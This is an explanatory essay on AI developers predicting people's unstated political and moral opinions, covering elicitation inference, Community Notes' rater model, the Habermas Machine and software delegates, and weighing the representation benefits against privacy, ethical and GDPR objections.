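# Inferring people's unstated political and moral opinions to guide AI systems: privacy, ethics and law

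## Why an AI developer would predict opinions that people never gave

Developers of AI systems sometimes want to know what people think about political and moral questions that nobody has asked them. One way to estimate this is with a statistical model that takes the answers a person did give, or other traces such as posts and purchases, and predicts what the same person would say about the remaining questions. An unstated opinion is a political or moral view that a person holds, or that a model predicts they hold, without having disclosed it to whoever makes the prediction. The definition has to include predicted views because a model will return an answer even for someone who has never thought about the question.

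One reason developers want these predictions is alignment, the effort to make an AI system act according to what people want or value. People want different things, so this definition doesn't settle whose wishes count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

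### Questions without an agreed answer

Much of what people ask a chatbot to do, such as finding an error in a spreadsheet, raises no such difficulty. But a user might ask whether the law should allow assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a seriously ill patient to end their life at the patient's request. The chatbot can take a side, set out the arguments or decline to discuss it, and whichever it does, some users will think it wrong.

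A developer that wants its AI to be neutral still has to choose between conflicting views of what the AI should say. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria for a good chatbot answer. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives, in rural Senegal. The criteria included a neutral tone that neither praises nor condemns the practice. Two other criteria conflicted, and a neutral tone is compatible with either. One was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and the other was to include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept polygyny.

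Developers can settle such things among themselves. OpenAI, for instance, publishes the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behavior. But the survey behind *CoVal* also gave the company a reason to look beyond its written rules, which were a poorer guide to what people wanted on some topics, including politics. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked answers by the Spec, and that disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

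Ordinary training has this problem too. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the preferred ones, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) points out that the standard version fits one measure of quality to everybody's judgments, which reduces real disagreement to a single majority compromise and can marginalize minority views. A model trained this way already contains a crude account of what people think.

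### A table that is mostly blank

Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people about assisted dying. It draws up 500 statements, some about the practice itself ("Doctors should be free to refuse to take part") and some about the chatbot ("It should explain the law to a dying user who asks"). Few people will respond to 500 statements, so each person marks whether they agree or disagree with 20. A table with a row for each person and a column for each statement has 500,000 cells, and the survey fills 20,000 of them. The developer must guess the other 96% or leave them empty.

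Real exercises look much like this. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person. Those votes filled roughly 3% of the table as it stood before moderators cut the list to 275 statements. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of fourteen consultations on the online platforms Polis, Remesh and Make.org. Dividing votes by cells shows that the share filled varies widely.

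| Consultation | People | Statements | Votes | Share of table filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation, Germany (Make.org) | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | 62% |
| Uber regulation, Taiwan (Polis) | 1,921 | 197 | 49,996 | 13% |
| Energy, Austria (Polis) | 1,756 | 1,039 | 133,048 | 7% |
| University campus protests (Remesh) | 309 | 1,020 | 6,066 | 2% |
| Future of Europe (Make.org) | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 0.4% |

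Participants on these platforms write statements as well as judging them, so the list tends to grow with the number of participants, and asking everyone to judge every statement becomes impractical. At ten seconds a judgment, the 500 statements on assisted dying would take each participant about 83 minutes, which is tedious but possible. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) considers the extreme case, in which every human being contributes one statement and then spends a year judging statements nonstop at that speed. Each person would get through 0.04% of the statements in that year, and judging them all would take more than 30 lifetimes.

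Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) formalized the problem in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*. With *N* people, *K* statements and *n* answers collected, they measure data efficiency as *NK*/*n*. In the assisted dying survey, this is 500,000/20,000, or 25, so there is one answer for every 25 pairs of person and statement. Their remedy, which they call elicitation inference, uses each person's answers and those of others to predict how that person would judge statements they were never shown. The methods resemble those that recommend films based on what similar viewers liked.

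A developer could also leave the blanks unfilled. If the survey distributes its statements evenly, 40 people will have judged each one, which gives an overall percentage with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That is enough to tell a popular statement from an unpopular one, but estimates for small groups are much less reliable. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 participants live with a serious disability and so have an obvious stake in the matter. On average, only two of them will have judged any given statement. Filling in the table adds predicted answers for the other 48, though their accuracy depends on the model.

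Some projects don't need to predict opinions that people never gave. Hitzig and colleagues kept 986 prompts and showed each participant at most 20 of them, about 2%, then scored chatbot answers from the ratings people gave.

### An answer, a guess and an estimate

Ana, a hypothetical participant in the assisted dying survey, agreed that doctors should be free to refuse. This is a stated opinion, which Ana knowingly gave to the developer. Ana never saw the statement "People with dementia should be able to consent in advance". If a model estimates an 80% probability that Ana disagrees with it, the developer holds an inferred opinion about one person. Ana may disagree, agree or have no view. An estimate that 38% of participants would support advance consent describes a group and doesn't name anyone in it.

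Even an inference that looks obvious is a guess about what someone thinks. Konya, Turan and colleagues distinguish what people have been observed to want from what someone has extrapolated, and give the example of a person who agrees that dogs are man's best friend and that nobody should harm people's friends. That person would probably agree that nobody should harm dogs, but has not said so. Inferring one view from another is much less safe on a subject such as assisted dying.

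Readers also can't tell from the wording of a group estimate how the developer calculated it. The 38% might be an average over the 40 people who judged the statement, in which case nobody has guessed Ana's opinion. Or it might be calculated from all 1,000 rows, 960 of which are guesses, including Ana's. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, built a system that works the second way. It puts a question to a small, varied subset of a group, predicts everyone else's answers from their demographic traits and their similarity to those who replied, and uses the filled-in answers to help choose what to ask next. The system is meant to learn about the group, but it does this by predicting an answer for each member who wasn't asked.

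### What the guesses are for

One purpose, the closest to ordinary polling, is to set a single policy for everybody. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, drafted guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each of the three runs took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 Americans. Participants wrote answers and voted on a small share of one another's. Elicitation inference then estimated every participant's agreement with every answer, so that the team could find statements with support across demographic divides. These estimates shaped the draft, but in the final test participants read the finished text and voted on it themselves, and between 75% and 81% supported it.

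Anthropic's exercise relied less on filling in missing votes. It ran on Polis, which, as Lequeu and colleagues explain, replaces each missing vote with the statement's average vote before sorting participants into opinion groups. Anthropic then kept the statements that passed a consensus threshold within both groups Polis found. When guesses help set a shared policy like this, a mistake about Ana alone hardly matters, but mistakes in the same direction about everyone like her do.

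A developer might also predict opinions to tailor answers to individual users. OpenAI expects that no single set of behaviors will suit everyone, invests in personalization alongside its common defaults, and has raised the possibility of several defaults that reflect different value systems. Users can choose such settings themselves, but if the system chooses for them, it has to infer their views. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot how to talk to her father, who wants an assisted death. The chatbot has inferred from earlier conversations that she probably opposes the practice, so it starts with hospice care and mentions the law last. With this kind of tailoring, a wrong guess affects the person it is about, who may never learn that the system made one.

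An even more ambitious use is to let the prediction stand in for a person in a vote or a debate. The experiments in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used language models to predict which of two policy proposals a participant would choose. The proposals came from the programs of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro, and the models generally did better than predictions from political orientation alone. *Habermolt* (2026) concerns AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. They are meant to relieve a bottleneck, since an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. Lequeu and colleagues, who want better inference and built tests to encourage it, accept it as a complement to broad participation but not as a substitute. They observe that inference attributes to people preferences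 they have not expressed, as would happen if Ana's predicted "no" on advance consent went into a binding count when she had never read the question.

### Guessing from other traces, and the law on personal data

A developer can predict people's opinions without surveying them. Attribute inference means predicting a trait of a person, such as party preference, from other data about them, and researchers call it an attack when someone does it against that person's interests. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, gives the example of a language model that inferred a Reddit user was in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver prominent there. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two language models on people's posts from Reddit and the forum Debate.org.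 Both models could reliably identify political alignment, even from discussion that was not explicitly political.

Ana at least knew that she was answering questions about assisted dying, whereas the Reddit user was only complaining about the commute. But the two cases overlap, because a developer that works out Ana's party from her twenty answers is also doing attribute inference.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, governs what organizations may do with information about people. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Article 9 gives the strictest protection to special category data, which includes personal data revealing political opinions or philosophical beliefs. Ana's twenty answers, stored beside her email address, are personal data and very probably special category data too. The 480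 guesses in her row are harder to classify because their status depends on how courts interpret "revealing".

People hold roughly four positions on whether a developer should make such guesses at all. Some think inference widens representation, because it gives participants weight on questions that nobody had time to ask them. Others think that working out a conviction someone has kept to themselves violates that person's privacy, whether or not anybody acts on the result. A third position, with roots in statistics, is that learning a general pattern violates nobody's privacy, and that any wrong lies in how a developer uses a guess or in what a person's own participation in the data reveals about them. Finally, some writers argue that the harm falls on groups, so that what a developer learns about disabled people or Catholics can wrong them collectively, even if it never stores a prediction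 about any one of them.

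## The case for inference: hearing people who were never asked

Supporters of inference argue that it saves participants' time. They add that the answers people do give can be unrepresentative, because a few enthusiasts often supply much of the data. Community Notes, for example, lets volunteers on the social network X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 1% of the 405,000 contributors entitled to write notes had written 31.2% of the notes. X publishes nothing about the contributors' demographics or politics.

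A well-recruited survey can go wrong in the same way on a single statement. Suppose the developer adds "A 90-day waiting period is too long" on the last evening, when most of the people still answering are under 35. Of the 40 people who judge it, 30 are under 35. 18 of them agree, as do 3 of the 10 older people, for a narrow majority of 21 out of 40. But under-35s make up a third of the 1,000 participants. If everyone had judged the statement and each age group had split the same way, 40% would have agreed.

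Pollsters correct for such imbalances by giving extra weight to people from groups that seldom respond, as Revel and Pénigaud explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025). This requires knowing which trait matters and who has it. A model trained on the votes can make a similar correction without knowing anyone's age, because it estimates each missing vote from that person's other answers.

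Software that sorts participants into opinion groups also has to handle missing votes. Polis fills them in with averages, so a Catholic nurse and a right-to-die campaigner get the same vote on any statement that neither has judged. This is already a crude guess about what they think. Lequeu and colleagues criticise the current methods for filling in missing votes, but they accept that votes this sparse misrepresent consensus, conflict and minority support.

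The moral argument for inferring the opinions of people who were never asked is that developers will build the system anyway. Konya and colleagues believe humanity should choose its own future, and argue that aiming powerful systems at anything other than what people want risks suppressing that choice. They represent what people want as a "will matrix", with a row for every person and a column for every item describing a possible future. No one could collect such a table, and they call it an approximation at best. But a developer that refuses to estimate it will still follow somebody's wishes, most likely its own or those of the people who answered the most questions.

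### How STUMP fills in the table

STUMP, an elicitation inference model that Konya and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines a language model with a latent factor model. A latent factor model gives each person and each statement a few numbers, and compares them to predict whether the person will agree with the statement. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match people's actual votes as closely as possible, so nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers mean.

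Suppose training gives Ana the numbers −1.5 and 0.4, and gives 0.8 and −0.5 to the statement that people with dementia should be able to consent in advance. The model multiplies the two first numbers together, does the same with the two second numbers, and adds the results: (−1.5 × 0.8) + (0.4 × −0.5) = −1.4. It then applies the sigmoid, a standard curve that turns any number into a probability, and gets 1/(1 + *e*^1.4), or about 0.20. The model therefore gives Ana a 20% chance of agreeing with the statement and an 80% chance of disagreeing.

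An ordinary latent factor model learns about a statement only from the votes on it, so it can't predict votes on a statement that nobody has judged. STUMP computes a statement's numbers from its wording. A language model converts the text into a long list of numbers, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and STUMP learns to reduce that list to the few it needs. In the version that Lequeu and colleagues tested, the prediction is σ(*u* · *W*ᵀ*e*), where *e* is the language model's list, *W* is the learned reduction, *u* holds the person's numbers and σ is the sigmoid. A new statement about dementia and advance consent therefore starts with numbers similar to those of older statements on the subject, and the votes on those statements help predict votes on the new one. Konya and colleagues designed the model to transfer what it learns from one language to another in the same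 way.

Their main finding is that the number of answers needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and statements grow, so the ratio *NK*/*n*, which was 25 in the assisted dying survey, keeps rising. Suppose 20 answers each are enough, and every participant also contributes one statement, so that *K* equals *N*. With 1,000 participants the ratio is 1,000,000/20,000, or 50. With 10,000 participants it is 100,000,000/200,000, or 500, though each person still answers only 20 questions. The ratio doesn't measure whether the guesses are right, so a program that filled the blanks at random would get the same score.

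Revel and Pénigaud give STUMP's reported accuracy as 75 to 80%. At that rate, between 96 and 120 of the 480 guesses in Ana's row would be wrong. Konya and colleagues also found that accuracy stopped improving after about five votes per person. That helps anyone who wants to ask people only a few questions, but it suggests that asking more would not have corrected many of those wrong guesses.

If the mistakes were random, they might matter little for a group total. Lequeu and colleagues checked this on their fourteen consultations by hiding some of the votes and having STUMP and rival methods predict them. They judged STUMP the best compromise. A rival based on networks of voters and statements was slightly more accurate but distorted the overall pattern of opinion more. They then compared each group's predicted approval of a statement with its real approval and recorded the largest gap among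 the groups. Even the best method on this measure, a plain latent factor model, had an average gap of 21.7 percentage points. This is a severe test because it counts only the worst-predicted group, but the worst case is what matters to someone who uses inference to hear from minorities.

In another of their tests, no method on any consultation kept 95% of the statements' overall approval rates within the range that the votes cast made plausible. This result is less damaging than it looks, because the range assumes that the people who voted on a statement were a fair sample of everyone. In the waiting-period example they weren't, and a model that corrected the imbalance could score worse for doing so.

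The "percent agree" score in Remesh's collective dialogue system estimates how many participants would agree with a response, though most of them never voted on it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes discussions between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders on the same platform. The software filled in the missing votes, then combined the results with participants' demographic details to calculate how far each segment agreed with each statement. Inference could be most useful for small segments, because they will have cast few votes on any one statement, but a gap of 20 points would also do the most harm there.

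Ding and colleagues' newer system also chooses whom to ask. When it could question only 10% of respondents, it improved predictions by more than 12% over the alternatives on one of three opinion datasets.

### How Community Notes infers a rater's politics

X began testing Community Notes in the United States in 2021 and extended it worldwide in 2023. Contributors rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. X wants to publish notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. X has never asked contributors about their politics, so the software must infer from the ratings alone who usually disagrees with whom.

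It does this with a latent factor model that normally has one factor per person:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater factor × note factor)

The software finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on leniency and helpfulness as on the factors, so the model tends to attribute a note's popularity to shared viewpoint where it can, and only the rest to the note itself.

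According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note with a helpfulness value of 0.40 or more counts as helpful, one at −0.08 or less counts as not helpful, and anything in between needs more ratings. X's full system adds further checks. An invented example has two notes, an overall mean of 0.20, and two raters who each have a leniency of 0.05. The left-leaning rater has a factor of −0.6 and the right-leaning rater 0.6.

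| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Left-leaning rater | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.76 |
| Right-leaning rater | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.45 − 0.06 = 0.64 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Helpful |

Now suppose that 90 of the 100 people who rate note A lean left, and 90 of the 100 who rate note B lean right. The average rating would be 0.64 for A and 0.65 for B, so a simple count would treat them alike. The formula separates them because it has estimated the raters' political leanings. This example illustrates the case for inference, since both groups of raters were unrepresentative and the software could correct for that without a questionnaire.

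The model has only one number per rater, the factor, to account for disagreement, and the best fit separates raters who split the same way on note after note. On X those splits are mostly partisan, so the factor becomes political even though the formula contains no political term. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 76.6% of ratings concerned political content.

They tested whether the same thing happens outside the United States. They estimated each account's politics from the members of parliament it followed, which didn't require Community Notes data, and compared this with the factors of the notes on its posts. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democrats had a positive one. Across 13 countries, the account's political position predicted the sign of the note's factor with an average AUC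 of 0.808. This means that, given one note with a positive factor and one with a negative factor, the politics of the two accounts would put the notes in the right order about 81% of the time. The AUC ranged from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the factor also partly followed attitudes towards elites and institutions.

These results concern the accounts that notes correct, so they don't show how often the software gets an individual rater's politics right. The closest evidence comes from the news outlets that American contributors cite in their notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a correlation of 0.744 between an outlet's independently rated political slant and the factor of the contributors who cited it. Other researchers already use the factor to measure ideology. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), which tested notes written by language models, sorted raters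 into left, neutral and right with boundaries at −0.15 and 0.15.

A single number may not be enough to describe a rater's views. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note a second factor, which they interpret as trust in institutions. In a test on ratings held back from training, the first factor cut the typical error from 0.377 to 0.309 on the scale from 0 to 1. The second cut it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference. A model with only one factor can fail to distinguish two conservatives who disagree about whether to believe public health agencies.

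Another of their tests is directly relevant to opinions people never gave. They estimated each rater's two factors without using any ratings of notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those factors to predict how the same people had rated COVID notes. The typical error was 0.271, compared with 0.384 when the model had no information about viewpoint. The model still needed other ratings of the COVID notes to estimate each note's position, but its information about the raters came entirely from their ratings of notes on other subjects.

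Inference can't make up for people not taking part. Andreou and Sirivianos analyzed 2.33 million Community Notes on X, of which only 1,921 were in Greek script. The Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The gap in publication rates disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, so the main problem was a lack of Greek raters.

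Bridging also has a drawback, since a true note on a divisive subject may never get support from both sides. Around the 2024 American presidential election, 6.9% of election-related notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.7% of notes overall. Meta has still adopted X's open-source algorithm as the basis for its own rating system. Anyone can recompute the factors from X's public ratings, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did for 821,250 contributors. Whether European law allows X to hold such estimates is a separate question.

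### How the Habermas Machine chooses a draft

Google DeepMind has used predicted opinions to help groups agree on a text. In 2022 Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could endorse, and used a second model to predict how much each person would approve of them. Tessler and colleagues presented a better-known successor, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate.

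Suppose Ana and four others use the software to discuss whether to legalize assisted dying. Each privately writes down an opinion. A language model reads all five and drafts 16 versions of a group statement. A reward model, which scores text, then uses each person's opinion to predict how much that person would like each draft. The software turns these 80 scores into five predicted rankings and combines them with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time by majority. It keeps only the winning draft.

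According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the software does this four times, so predictions eliminate 60 of 64 drafts before Ana ranks any. The five people then rank the remaining four drafts themselves, and the Schulze method picks one. They write comments on it, and a further round produces the final statement.

Tessler and colleagues found that groups using the machine moved towards a common position, and that minority opinions had some influence on the winning statements. Chooi and colleagues reply that this influence holds only on average, because the Schulze method favors majorities. In their hypothetical example, a language model writes 100 summaries, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If voters see no difference between the neutral summaries, and slightly more than half prefer the insulting one, the insulting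 one wins.

They would give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. If 30% of a group all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a draft, that draft can't win. The insulted minority would easily meet this test, since it prefers 99% of the alternatives. Chooi and colleagues tried several voting rules on opinions that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people, and found that the Schulze method could choose drafts that sizable groups would have blocked. Their simulation doesn't show how often this happens in real groups. And when a model supplies the rankings, the veto protects a minority only if the model has correctly predicted what its members dislike.

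### Representative slates and software delegates

A group that disagrees deeply may have no common statement worth publishing. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes a slate of several statements, chosen so that each substantial body of opinion is represented. Suppose 100 people have described their views on assisted dying and the slate has room for five statements, so each should represent 20 people. A language model writes a statement designed to please at least 20 of them as much as possible, and predicts how every participant would rate it. The 20 predicted to like it most are then set aside. The model writes the next statement for the remaining 80, and continues until it has five.

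The model can write a statement nobody thought of, which is an advantage over picking from what participants wrote. The method also has a mathematical guarantee, a version of what voting theorists call justified representation. In the example, no 20 people could all prefer the same missing statement to everything on the slate. But the proof assumes that the language model perfectly predicts how people would rate a statement and always finds the best one to write, so with real models the guarantee depends on how accurately they do both.

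The team used the method to produce five statements representing American opinion on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked these about as much as statements from a language model that was simply asked for them, which is awkward for the theory. The procedure can still be useful, because average liking can be high even when a group of 20 is left unrepresented. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) continues the work and still lists predicting people's preferences over newly written statements among the main challenges.

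Augmented democracy would extend prediction by giving each citizen a software delegate that learns their views and votes for them. The idea is attractive because elected representatives already act for voters on hundreds of questions that nobody put to those voters. Someone who votes for Lula because of his health policy also helps to pass his policies on taxes and guns. A delegate that can predict where that voter would side with Bolsonaro represents them more closely than their party does. The experiments on the two Brazilian politicians' proposals gave this idea some support, and projects such as *Habermolt* extend the delegate's role from voting to debate.

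Isaac Asimov described an extreme version in his 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and uses the answers to work out the election result.

### Whether a predicted vote counts as a vote

Many people would object that a predicted vote isn't a vote, however accurate it is. Voting is something a person does, and people often make up their minds by doing it. Revel and Pénigaud point out that what people say they want depends on the options they are given, whether the ballot is secret and what they have heard from others. A model trained on Ana's twenty answers may correctly predict what she would say about advance consent this afternoon, but it can't predict that a conversation with a dementia nurse would change her mind. If the software has already voted for her, she has less reason to have that conversation.

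Even perfect predictions would also leave open how to combine them. Suppose seven people rank three possible laws. Four put *a* first, then *b*, then *c*. Two prefer *b*, then *c*, then *a*, and one prefers *c*, then *b*, then *a*. Law *a* wins if only first choices count, but if a first place earns two points and a second place one, *b* wins by nine points to eight. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that there is no single collective will for a computer to find. They welcome these tools as a way for citizens to see where others stand, but oppose using them to make binding decisions. They fear that a government could present an inferred result as exactly what the people want, and then treat anyone who disagreed as opposing the people.

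Defenders of inference can accept nearly all of this, because in most of the systems that people have used, predictions don't determine the final result. The members of a Habermas Machine group rank the final four drafts themselves. In the Remesh process that Revel and Pénigaud describe, experts review the statements and participants then vote on them. Konya and colleagues also put their finished AI guidelines to a vote. These systems use predictions to choose which proposals are worth people's limited time, a job that a chair or committee would otherwise do with less information about what everyone thinks. This defense doesn't cover software delegates, which exist to cast the vote, unless citizens can check and overrule them. It also leaves open whether people would accept the arrangement or would rather answer more questions.

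It also understates how much a shortlist matters. If the reward model predicts Ana's preferences wrongly, the draft she would have liked best may be among the 60 she never sees, and her ranking of the other four won't reveal the mistake. Developers could check for such errors by adding a few randomly chosen rejected drafts to the final ranking. If people regularly preferred these to the shortlisted ones, the predictions would be keeping drafts that people prefer out of the vote.

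## The case that guessing a person's opinion is itself a wrong

Suppose the model correctly predicts that Ana opposes letting people with dementia give advance consent to assisted dying. Nobody ever looks at the prediction, and it slightly improves the chatbot's policy on assisted dying. Some philosophers would say the developer has still wronged her, because it was up to her whether to tell anyone her opinion. Other critics care more about the consequences. People may become wary of exploring an idea, the guess may be wrong, or it may reach someone who holds it against them. Critics often raise these objections together, but a developer could address some of them much more easily than others.

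### Private facts in public information

In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of the people a user followed and alerted the user when someone seemed to be struggling. It did this without telling the people who wrote the tweets or asking for their consent. The charity argued that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. Critics started a petition within a couple of days, and nine days after the launch the charity took the app down and never brought it back.

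Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use Radar to argue against a view they trace to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. On Thomson's view, people who make information public, even by accident, waive their right to privacy over it. Rumbold and Wilson take this to cover anything that others can work out from the information. They reply that people can waive a right only on purpose. Someone who leaves the keys in a car has been careless but still owns the car. Likewise, people keep their right to privacy over facts that they didn't know others could infer and wouldn't have wanted to publish.

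Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to encourage medical research. She doesn't realize that a geneticist could use it to identify a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher called Brian does so and tells the newspapers. Most people would probably agree that Brian wrongs her. Rumbold and Wilson then go further, imagining that Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces her condition from the stories she tells. They accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy by making the effort to deduce it, even if he keeps the answer to himself. This claim matters for Ana because her predicted answer may never leave the developer's server.

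The duty they describe covers only what an observer has reason to think someone wanted to keep private. They would allow researchers to detect flu from tweets, since flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their colds evidently don't mind others knowing. They wouldn't allow researchers to detect suicidal thoughts the same way. It's harder to tell whether the duty covers political opinions, because one person may put a party sign in the garden while a neighbor with the same views might lose friends if they became known.

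Ana volunteered for a survey on assisted dying, so there is little reason to think she would have refused to answer one more question about it. It would be different if she had seen the statement about dementia and skipped it. Software that fills in skipped questions the same way as unasked ones may be overriding a person's decision not to answer.

### Reading a diary and predicting what is in it

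Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, argues that it makes no difference in principle whether a developer has discovered something about Ana or only calculated a probability. Munch considers inferences of this form: most people with a certain feature have a certain trait, this person has the feature, so this person probably has the trait. Such reasoning can justify high confidence, though not certainty. Munch finds that the leading explanations of why it is wrong to, say, X-ray someone's safe also apply to statistical inference, either directly or with some plausible further assumptions. Munch therefore suggests that people have an interest in "credal privacy", which protects them from others becoming confident about their private affairs as well as knowing about them.

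Suppose an employer obtains a blurred photograph of a page from Ana's diary and is 80% sure that she opposes advance consent, a view the employer dislikes. Another employer buys the model's prediction and is also 80% sure. Either might pass her over for promotion, and both have taken away her choice of whether to tell them. If the first employer wrongs her, it's hard to see why the second doesn't, unless the only wrong is intruding on her diary.

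The comparison with reading a diary works only when the two methods are about equally reliable, and a prediction can look more revealing than it is. In the survey, an estimated 38% of participants would support advance consent, so guessing "no" for everyone would be right about 62% of the time. The model's 80% accuracy is 18 points better than that, whereas a legible diary would leave no doubt. Munch also doesn't say which inferences violate privacy, because that depends on which explanation of the wrong is correct.

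Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite conclusion, that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it. In Mainz's example, Jones often talks about his pickup truck to his neighbor Tim, a data scientist. Tim trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones didn't want Tim to know this, but he chose to talk about the truck and the data were public, so Mainz sees no point at which Tim did anything wrong. The same principle would explain why X-raying a safe seems worse than predicting what is in it, because the person with the X-ray machine had no right to collect the evidence.

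Mainz also thinks Rumbold and Wilson's view asks too much of people. If Tim already knows what the truck suggests and can't avoid drawing the conclusion, he would seem to have a duty to look away from the driveway, or cover his ears when Jones starts talking.

This is a good objection to a duty on neighbors, but Mainz's own principle excuses less of what developers do than it first appears to. Mainz concedes that companies and governments may have obtained much of their personal data illegitimately, and the principle doesn't excuse inferences from such data. In another of Mainz's examples, a man tells a doctor that he is on dialysis, without realizing that this reveals a kidney problem. The doctor is allowed to infer this. But if the doctor asked about dialysis to learn about the man's kidneys, knowing that he would miss the connection and would rather keep the problem private, Mainz suggests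 that the doctor may have obtained the answer by deception.

A developer that asks Ana 20 questions so that it can predict her answers to 480 more, without telling her, is acting uncomfortably like that doctor. If it tells her and she agrees, Rumbold and Wilson also have much less to object to, because she has knowingly allowed the inference. For surveys, then, the two sides differ less than their principles suggest. They still disagree strongly about the Reddit user who complained about a hook turn, because nobody asked that user's permission.

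### People guess each other's politics every day

Most people have guessed how a colleague votes from a remark, a newspaper or a car, and few of them think they did anything wrong. Rumbold and Wilson recognise that this is a problem for their view. Their examples include working out over a family meal that your sister has lost her job. They reply that people often can't help drawing such conclusions, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. They add that infringing a right is sometimes justified, as when you tell the family about your sister's job so that they can support her. But they accept that you infringe her right to privacy if you know she is hiding something and set out to deduce it, a conclusion many readers will find too strict.

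Critics of inference more often reply that software is different because of its scale and permanence. *The Dangers of Surveillance* (Richards, 2013) cites the sociologist David Lyon's definition of surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details for purposes such as influence or management. A neighbor's hunch about Jones hardly fits this definition, since the neighbor doesn't write it down, will probably forget it, and couldn't guess the opinions of a whole country.

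In the assisted dying survey, by contrast, the developer fills in 480,000 blanks with guesses. If it stores the guesses, they don't fade, and an employee who has never met Ana could look her up by name. Ana also has no chance to correct the guess about her, as Jones can when he talks to Tim over the fence.

This explains why a legislator might regulate companies and leave neighbors alone. It doesn't show that any single guess is a wrong, since many acts that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous in bulk. It also suggests a remedy, which is for the developer to calculate Ana's row, use it to estimate what the group thinks, and delete it the same afternoon. Deletion would largely address the objection to permanence, but it wouldn't address Rumbold and Wilson's objection, because the developer would already have worked out what Ana hasn't said.

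### Views that people are still forming

A secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, which makes votes harder to buy or punish. But a prediction may be enough for an employer who wants to get rid of political opponents. A model that could predict with 90% accuracy how staff vote would weaken the ballot's protection, even if every ballot stayed secret.

The secret ballot protects a decision someone has already made. *Intellectual Privacy* (Richards, 2008) starts with freedom of thought and extends protection to people's reading and confidential conversations. Richards's later article divides this theory into a moral claim, that citizens should be free to make up their own minds about ideas, political or trivial, and an empirical claim, that people who know others are watching them think and read will drift towards "the mainstream and the boring".

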